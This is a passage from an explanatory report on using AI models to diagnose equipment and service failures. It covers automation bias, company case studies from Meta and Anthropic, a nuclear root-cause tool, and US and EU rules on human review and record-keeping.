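In the discussion, the practitioners repeatedly said the cited evidence was one of the most valuable parts of a report. It led them to relevant log entries before they had decided whether to believe the diagnosis, and was still useful if they rejected the diagnosis. They wanted direct links to the logs because a wrong timestamp could make an entry hard to find.

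The participants found the confidence value hard to interpret, understandably, since nobody had calibrated it. They still wanted the report to show it near the top when it was low or medium, which would be sensible if low values marked the weaker diagnoses.

The practitioners also warned that a plausible but wrong report could continue to influence an investigation after the reader had set it aside. One said that if an AI reports that something looks normal, "then you might not even think about looking there." An engineer who rejects the diagnosis "the bearing failed" may not notice that she has accepted "inlet pressure normal" from the same report. After rejecting a diagnosis, she should therefore recheck everything the AI ruled out. The study didn't measure how often this influence occurs.

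Some of the practitioners' preferences could make errors harder to catch. They suggested hiding the assumptions and limitations at first, and found remarks about the AI's retrieval limits confusing and irrelevant to the failure. But if the AI stopped reading a log at a size limit, the entry that explains the failure may have come after that point. One plain sentence beside the diagnosis would make this information easier to use, such as "The AI read the pump log only up to 02:10."

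They expected the reports to help most with unfamiliar failures and less experienced staff, because experienced staff said they needed little help with familiar failures. This is reasonable, but the reports would then go to the readers least able to judge them. In the mammogram experiment, the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

### What Meta and Anthropic report about their own tools

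Companies that run large computer services have used AI to diagnose live failures for longer than most plants have. The companies reported the incidents below themselves and chose which ones to describe, and nobody outside the companies checked their accounts.

In June 2024, Meta described a tool that looks for the code change behind a failure. The search can start with thousands of recent changes, which fixed rules cut to a few hundred, for example by checking which programs the affected system uses. An LLM then compares up to 20 changes at a time and keeps the five most likely causes from each batch, repeating this until only five remain. Starting from 300 changes, the first round would leave 75, the second 20, and the third five.

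Meta tested the tool on past investigations, using only the information available when each one began. The true cause was among the tool's five suggestions in 42% of cases. In the other 58%, an engineer who checked all five correctly would have found that none was responsible. The tool searched only code changes, so it could not have suggested a broken disk as the cause.

The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, so the 42% is a historical figure. Such a tool can still suggest wrong causes and mislead engineers, a risk Meta identified. As safeguards, Meta let engineers reproduce the results independently and withheld low-confidence answers. It didn't report how often engineers followed a wrong suggestion, so its account doesn't show whether the safeguards worked.

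A more recent account is *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk Alex Palcuie gave at the QCon London software conference in March 2026. Palcuie is one of the engineers at Anthropic who keep the service that runs its AI model, Claude, working, and he describes using Claude to investigate that service's failures. He now usually consults Claude before opening his own monitoring screens, but he says it cannot fix incidents by itself. He considers it superhuman at gathering evidence but does not trust it to tell causes from correlations.

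His main example is a failure that recurs often. When Claude answers a user, its servers save intermediate results from the prompt in a store called a cache, so they don't have to recompute them for every new word. If the servers lose the cache, they suddenly have to reprocess many prompts. On a graph, requests roughly double just as errors appear, and then both fall together. Each time Palcuie asked Claude to explain such a graph, it concluded that demand had risen and the company needed more servers. In fact, the extra load came from losing the cache.

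Higher demand and a lost cache would both produce this graph. A record of when the cache emptied would help distinguish the two causes. Adding servers might even reduce the errors, because they could absorb some of the reprocessing, and this would make the wrong diagnosis seem right.

Palcuie had corrected Claude on this six or seven times. A note in its instructions fixed this mistake, but he expects it to keep confusing correlation with cause in other situations. So an engineer who catches an AI's error and adds a rule about it can't assume that the AI has become better at similar cases.

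Palcuie recognises the pattern because he has seen the outage many times, and he thinks a new colleague would immediately accept the capacity explanation. New colleagues also benefit from the tool. In another incident, someone who had been on the team for two or three months used Claude to search the logs and found the file and line where the program was crashing before Palcuie had finished reading two pages. Claude's fast searching is enough to find that line, but rejecting the capacity explanation requires knowledge of how the service fails, which the newcomer doesn't have yet.

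Palcuie also has Claude draft post-incident reports. He finds it good at assembling the timeline but "really bad at root causes", because it settles on one cause and lacks the system's history, such as why a team never tested its backup database. So he tells Claude to insert a task for a human wherever it is unsure, and the report becomes official only after people have resolved all the tasks. Claude can also be wrong without inserting a task, so somebody still has to review the whole report, as Palcuie urges.

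Another Anthropic team uses Claude as the first responder when the systems that automatically test new code fail. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes this and also promotes the product behind it. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. The account says Claude isn't always right the first time but gives no error rate.

Claude adds an entry to a file of lessons after every incident and reads that file before every new investigation. This should help it recognise a repeat incident, but a wrong cause in the file could influence its first guess the next time. Engineers therefore need to review the entries as carefully as the diagnoses. Claude also uses many of the same data connections to investigate an incident and to check whether the repair worked, so the same false data could mislead it both times.

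### Real investigations in which the AI's answer mattered

In Palcuie's most detailed success story, Claude redirected an investigation into errors that the service began returning on New Year's Eve 2025. Claude traced the errors to a fault in the image-processing code. Because that code had been running for weeks without trouble, Claude then looked at the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and all had started at roughly the same time. They belonged to a batch of about 4,000 similar accounts, most of which had never sent anything. Claude concluded that this was fraud.

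Palcuie says he would have reported a software bug and stopped there. The bug did directly cause the errors, but it didn't explain why they began that night. Claude looked for what had changed, which led it to the accounts. Palcuie says his colleagues in charge of account abuse confirmed the fraud, but he doesn't describe how.

Anthropic's other account opens with a simpler example, but one that includes a test of the diagnosis. One evening, an engineer learned that about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced this to a software setting switched on that morning. A colleague switched it off, and three minutes later Claude reported that the rules for skipping the tests were gone and the error rate was back to normal. However, this evidence that the problem was gone also came from Claude.

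Software companies also publish comparisons of how quickly their AI and their engineers diagnose incidents. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) reports that the company's AI assistant found the root cause of a real incident 3.5 times faster than its staff did. Grafana Labs sells monitoring tools, so it had a commercial reason to publicise an incident in which its assistant was faster.

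Each of these cases comes from a company that sells an AI product, and all of them concern software. None is an independent account of an AI diagnosis misleading or correcting an investigation at a power station, a railway or any other physical plant. Such cases may well exist but go unpublished, since a company has little reason to report that an AI sent its repair crew to the wrong machine. Until somebody documents them, a plant has to judge the risk from experiments and from cases in computer services.

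### How far a computer service resembles a plant

A large computer service and a plant present some of the same difficulties: a failure in one part produces symptoms elsewhere, several teams each know part of the system, and the person on call may have to make decisions in the middle of the night. An AI that mistakes extra load for the cause of an outage could just as easily mistake vibration for the cause of a pump trip.

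The successes are less likely to carry over to physical plants. Claude could find the 22 images because the service had stored the failing requests in full, whereas a plant may measure a pump at only a few points. A software change is also much easier to undo than the replacement of a pump bearing, which a crew can't reverse in three minutes. Palcuie advises that if Claude identifies a recent change as a possible cause and reversing it is easy, engineers should reverse it and see whether the errors stop.

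Engineers at a busy service also see far more failures than those at a well-run plant. Palcuie had seen the lost-cache outage often enough to recognise it, while a plant engineer might see a blocked strainer once in several years. Palcuie still shares Bainbridge's worry about lost skill, and fears that junior staff will miss the easy incidents that used to prepare them for the hard ones. That concern should be greater at a plant, where failures are rarer.

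When a step can't be undone, people have to question the diagnosis before they act. After an oxygen tank exploded on the Apollo 13 spacecraft, ground controllers recommended closing a valve that fed one of its fuel cells, because the oxygen pressure was still falling. The decision was effectively final, so even if somebody later found a way to restore the pressure, the spacecraft would still have lost most of its main power supply. The flight director, Lunney, was in much the same position as an engineer whose AI has recommended a drastic repair, although no AI was involved.

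Woods and colleagues reproduce the conversation. Lunney asked whether the pressure might be levelling off, which would have been a reason to wait. The controller replied that it was falling more slowly, but that this was to be expected with less pressure left in the tank. The slower fall was therefore not evidence that the leak was stopping. Lunney asked again whether he was sure, and approved the step only after the controller had consulted his support team, who all agreed. Lunney later called this "stalling" and said he had wanted to avoid a serious mistake that would make things worse. He could not have known that the explosion had already shut the valve.

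## Review procedures and legal duties in safety-critical industries

Lunney asked his questions out of his own caution. A company can't rely on every engineer to do that at the end of a long shift, so it writes procedures that require engineers to ask them, and in some industries the law requires the company to investigate causes. Software now enforces some of these procedures.

### An investigation that cannot close with a blank

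In *Integrating Data and Causal Reasoning to Automate Root Cause Analysis* (2026), Mandelli and Wang of Idaho National Laboratory propose DACKAR, a program for investigating equipment failures in nuclear plants. They designed it to counter the habits of fixing on the most obvious symptom, stopping at the first plausible cause, and overlooking records of earlier failures.

DACKAR takes in instrument readings, plant documents such as work orders and old investigations, the maintenance status of the equipment, and a model of how the components connect and fail. For each possible cause it checks whether the plant model allows it, whether the abnormal readings began before the failure, what the documents say, whether maintenance was up to date, and whether other plants have had the same fault. It then computes

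score = w₁ × structure + w₂ × timing + w₃ × readings + w₄ × documents + w₅ × governance

where governance mostly reflects the maintenance programme. The weights add up to 1 and depend on the kind of cause. For worn equipment they are 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. For a gap in the inspection programme they are 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.55 and 0.30, which makes sense because a missed inspection shows up in paperwork, not in a vibration log. But it also means that the same improvement in the documents, say 0.2, adds 0.04 to one score and 0.11 to the other. An engineer shouldn't read the scores as probabilities, and Mandelli and Wang say that they aren't.

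Supporting documents raise a cause's score, and contradictory ones lower it without eliminating the cause. The plant's own records carry the most weight. For failure reports shared through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, the paper gives a weight of 0.8 in one place and 0.4 in another, so a plant would need to settle which weight to use before applying the formula.

The program sorts causes into 12 categories: six for proximate causes, five for contributing causes and one for the root cause, which is a weakness in the organisation. Every category needs either a scored hypothesis or a recorded reason for leaving it out. In the pump example, somebody would have had to consider the inlet, and perhaps the strainer, under the category for influences from upstream equipment.

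Any of four conditions blocks the investigation from closing until the engineer documents a response: an unexamined category, missing data, strong contradictory evidence, or a gap of less than 0.05 between the two highest scores. The program also links every score to its source record and calculation, so a colleague can trace a conclusion without interviewing the person who reached it. An LLM writes only the narrative, and a fixed template replaces that text if the text fails a validity check.

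### What a complete form cannot guarantee

Mandelli and Wang tested DACKAR on one invented event, a leaking check valve in a cooling-water system. Five runs produced identical scores, which shows that the calculation is repeatable but not that it finds the right cause. Nobody has compared engineers who use DACKAR with engineers who don't.

An inspection interval longer than the manufacturer allowed scored highest, at 0.456, followed by erosion of the valve's seat at 0.454. DACKAR flagged the near tie and required more investigation before anyone could record a single primary finding, which is much better than choosing one based on a difference of 0.002.

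However, both causes can apply, since a seat can erode unnoticed when nobody inspects it often enough. Under DACKAR's own categories, the erosion is a proximate cause and the inspection gap is a contributing one. An engineer would probably do better to investigate both than to look for a test that separates them. The only candidate at the root-cause level, the plant's decision to dismiss a warning from other plants, scored lowest of the five that remained, so a manager who fixed only the top-ranked cause would leave the root cause unaddressed.

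The example also contains a weak argument that passed every check. A report from other plants linked the valve's production batch to seats that failed after 12 to 24 months of use. A teardown had found this valve's seat dimensions normal, which Mandelli and Wang consider compatible with a batch defect because the defect appears only with use. But the valve had been in service for about six years, so unless somebody had replaced the seat, a defect that appears within two years is a poor explanation for the leak. The analysis leaves out this mismatch in timing, which an engineer would see by asking when such a defect should have appeared.

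Some of the program's rules could make it miss a cause. It considers only components that the plant model connects to the failure. It also filters out tentative statements when it extracts causal links from documents, so it would discard a fitter's note that debris "may have" blocked the strainer. Yet it would give full weight, as a plant record, to an old investigation report with a confident but wrong finding about which part was at fault.

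A category counts as covered if it contains one hypothesis with any score. Engineers clear a flag by documenting a response, so someone in a hurry can repeatedly write "considered, not applicable." The form helps by making the omission visible to later readers, but someone who knows the equipment still has to read it.

### Hazard analysis of the tool

While DACKAR checks an investigation, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* proposes checking the AI system that helps with safety analysis, using STPA, a method for finding unsafe control actions. The paper is about tools that predict hazards, but the method transfers easily to RCA. The table applies STPA's four ways an action can be unsafe to an AI reporting the cause of the pump trip.

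| How the action can be unsafe | At the pump | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The AI doesn't report that the inlet pressure was unavailable | Every report lists the instruments the AI couldn't read |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The AI names the bearing although the records fit the strainer equally well | The AI can return "undetermined" |
| It comes at the wrong time | The report arrives before the pump's own recorder has sent its data | The system holds the report until the data arrive |
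| It stops too soon | The AI stops reading the log at a size limit | The report states the time of the last entry read |

The paper's analysis found hazards outside the diagnosis, such as a model that changes between two runs, a request that nobody logged, and a tampered system description that influences the result. It derived 29 principles from these hazards and tied each to a place in the software. Two strong models that analysed the tool's design recovered all 8 principles governing the surrounding software, while a weaker pair recovered 3. A company that leaves this analysis to a weaker model could therefore miss most of the hazards, and using any model for it means relying on an AI to find its own weaknesses.

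Two of the safeguards would suit an RCA tool. If the automatic checks find errors, the engineer can read the report but cannot send out the finished version without entering a justification, which the software records word for word. The software also logs every call to the model, but by default it stores only hashes, short codes computed from the prompts and answers. A hash can show that a text hasn't changed, but nobody can recover the text from it. An accident investigator would need the text, so a plant should keep that too.

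The automatic checks look for faults of form, such as vague wording or a missing confidence statement. They can't tell whether the bearing failed.

### An expert with something to do

In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) focus on the role of the people who work with AI. The group includes staff of power grids, railways and an air traffic service. They share Bainbridge's worry about people who only supervise a machine, and they suggest making the person a "director" who gives the AI its tasks. In an investigation, the engineer would choose which causes the AI examines and which test to run next.

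A plant needs both kinds of safeguard because they address different failures. A log of model versions can show that a supplier changed the model overnight, which even an attentive engineer can't see, but it doesn't help when an engineer has stopped paying attention. Mussi and colleagues' paper is a perspective article rather than an experiment, and it deals more with running a network than with explaining its failures. They acknowledge that evidence on how transparency affects people's performance is limited, and that the feasible extent of human oversight is still an open question.

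In one railway example, the signalling is independent of the system in which people and AI reschedule trains, so a bad rescheduling decision cannot create a dangerous situation, even if nobody notices it. A plant can apply the same principle by ensuring that the AI cannot control a pump's protective trip. A wrong diagnosis could still waste a night's work, but it couldn't switch off the protection.

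Mark Paradies, who has long worked on investigation methods, thinks the reviewer's expertise matters most. In *Can You Improve Your Investigations with AI?* (2026), he criticises an AI product whose promoters said that users needed little or no training. He says such users wouldn't know whether the results were accurate or what evidence to collect for the AI. He wants someone with expert knowledge of root-cause analysis to review every AI decision, and says that telling investigators to be careful has little long-term effect on their scepticism.

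Paradies's firm, System Improvements, sells the TapRooT method of RCA and courses in it, so it profits if companies believe that reviewers need expert training. It is also developing an AI add-on. Six months earlier, he had written in *AI for Root Cause Analysis* (Paradies, 2025) that the disadvantages of using AI for this work outweighed the advantages for now. Neither article offers data. Still, the experiments on warnings and on experienced radiologists are consistent with his argument, and his commercial interest doesn't make it wrong. He may understate the need for reviewers to know the equipment. An expert in RCA methods who doesn't know the pump could approve a well-structured investigation of the wrong part.

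### What US law requires

Criterion XVI of Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations sets the main duty for nuclear plants. The plant must promptly identify and correct conditions that harm quality. If a condition is significant, the plant must also determine the cause, act to prevent a repeat, and document and report the condition, its cause, and the action taken. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies nearly the same wording to spent fuel storage in *§ 72.172 Corrective action*, which requires the report to reach "appropriate levels of management".

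The rule does not mention AI, and it lets the plant choose its method. A company may therefore use an AI to help determine a cause, but the company remains responsible for the determination. If it approves a worn bearing as the cause and the pump trips again because of the strainer, it can't defend itself by saying that the software was usually right. Appendix B also requires training that keeps staff proficient in work affecting quality, which is relevant to a plant whose engineers have stopped diagnosing faults themselves.

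The NRC is revising these rules. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes a shorter set of quality requirements, Appendix T, as a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. Appendix T would be open only to plants that repeat an existing design, and its requirements align with Appendix B, according to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

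Outside checks on investigations are also getting lighter. The NRC sends teams to inspect how plants find and correct their own problems. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that these inspections will take place every three years, with two inspectors instead of four. A poor AI diagnosis could then go unread by an inspector for years, or indefinitely.

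US process-safety law is more specific about who must investigate. Under 29 CFR 1910.119(m), an employer must investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release of a highly hazardous chemical. The investigation must begin within 48 hours. The team must include at least one person who knows the process, a contract employee if the incident involved a contractor's work, and others with the knowledge and experience to investigate it thoroughly.

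An AI can't fill any of those places on the team, and one engineer approving a report alone doesn't count as a team. The final report must describe the factors that contributed to the incident, and a report that lists only "bearing failure" would probably not meet this requirement. The employer must also resolve the findings, document the corrective actions, review the report with the affected workers and keep it for five years. The rule sets no completion deadline that an AI report, ready in minutes, could help the company meet.

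### Whether the EU AI Act covers a tool that explains past failures

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An engineer lacks that authority if her rejection of a diagnosis has no effect because her manager has already ordered the bearing.

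These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

The EU AI Act classifies particular uses of AI as high-risk, not whole sectors, although Mussi and colleagues describe energy and mobility as high-risk sectors under it. In the text adopted in 2024, the relevant entry covers AI intended as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry might cover AI for a cooling pump in a waterworks, but it doesn't cover AI for the same pump in an ordinary factory. Separate EU laws govern rail and aviation equipment, and Article 14 affects that equipment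 only when the EU writes the article's requirements into those laws.

A safety component either performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. A tool that reads archived records to explain last month's pump failure performs no safety function, and a wrong answer from it creates no immediate danger, so on the most natural reading it is not high-risk. A wrong answer could lead to a wrong repair and then to another failure, which might hurt someone, but several human decisions come in between. If such an indirect link were enough, much ordinary maintenance software would also count as a safety component.

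The tool's legal category could change if operators used it to decide whether restarting a waterworks pump was safe. The maker's stated purpose also matters. If the manual limits the tool to investigations and a company uses it for live safety decisions, the company may have turned it into a high-risk system and taken on the maker's legal duties. Engineers need to check the tool's diagnoses whatever its legal category.

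### Guidance from regulators

Guidance fills some of the gap, though little of it is about RCA. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise keeping people responsible for safety decisions and warn against leaving such decisions to LLMs. They also recommend exporting data from control systems without giving the AI permanent access to them. For the pump, engineers would send the AI copies of the inlet pressure record rather than give it a connection through which it could restart the motor.

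In a 2024 joint paper, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States linked the scrutiny an AI system needs to its autonomy and the consequences if it fails. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency similarly distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that shares the work or acts more independently. A tool that only proposes causes would rank low in autonomy on both scales. But a plant should judge the tool by how people use it, because if everyone accepts the causes it proposes, it has more influence than its autonomy level suggests.

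Under an older European rule, a railway that makes a significant change affecting safety, including a change in how it operates or organises work, must assess the risks and have an independent body examine the assessment. The rule doesn't mention AI, but letting an AI decide which signal faults get a full investigation could well be such a change.

### Who signs, and what goes on record

Neither US rule specifies who must approve an AI diagnosis, so companies have to decide. A sensible choice is someone who could have carried out the investigation without the AI. The approver also needs access to the original records and the authority to delay the repair, and should not be judging their own earlier maintenance work.

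The law sometimes requires more than one person to investigate an incident or check the remedy. A team must investigate serious chemical incidents. At a US nuclear plant, if the remedy changes the design of safety equipment, Appendix B requires someone other than the original designer to verify the new design. The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, so this rule does not cover root-cause analyses of equipment failures.

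Beyond these cases, a second reviewer is worthwhile when a step is hard to undo, when two causes remain about equally likely, or when the first reviewer has no experience with that kind of fault. The second reviewer should examine the evidence before seeing the first reviewer's verdict and, if possible, get a reading from another source, because otherwise both reviewers could approve a conclusion based on the same faulty sensor.

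The record should let a stranger repeat the decision a year later.

| What to keep | What it lets a later reader find out |
|---|---|
| The AI's original report, unedited | What the engineer changed |
| The model version, instructions and data it used | Whether a later version would have had the same weakness |
| The causes the engineer wrote down first | Whether the AI's report steered her |
| The values she read and the tests she ordered | Whether she examined the evidence or only opened it |
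| Her decision, its time and any open items | What she knew when she acted, and what would reopen the case |

The AI Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. That is too short for root-cause analysis, since engineers may discover that an analysis named the wrong cause only when the equipment fails again. The five-year period in the process-safety rule is a better guide.

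### When there is no time to check

A procedure can satisfy all of this on paper and still leave the engineer no time to do it. Mussi and colleagues use a concept from grid control that makes the problem easy to see:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action takes

Suppose the compressor must be off by 02:44 if cooling doesn't return, and an orderly shutdown takes 10 minutes, so the engineer must decide by 02:34. If the AI's report arrives at 02:20, she has 14 minutes, but opening the strainer to check the cause takes an hour. She can't validate the cause, and if the procedure requires her to sign off on it, she will sign without checking. She can still approve the shutdown, because it is safe whichever cause is right. The form should let her do that without confirming the cause.

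Office reviewers can also receive reports faster than they can check them. If 30 AI reports arrive in an eight-hour shift, a reviewer has 16 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, she can do ten, even without a break. Her manager can assign more reviewers, send fewer reports for full review or accept that 20 will go unchecked. In the last case, the company should mark those 20 "not reviewed", because if every report were signed, nobody could tell later which ten she had checked.
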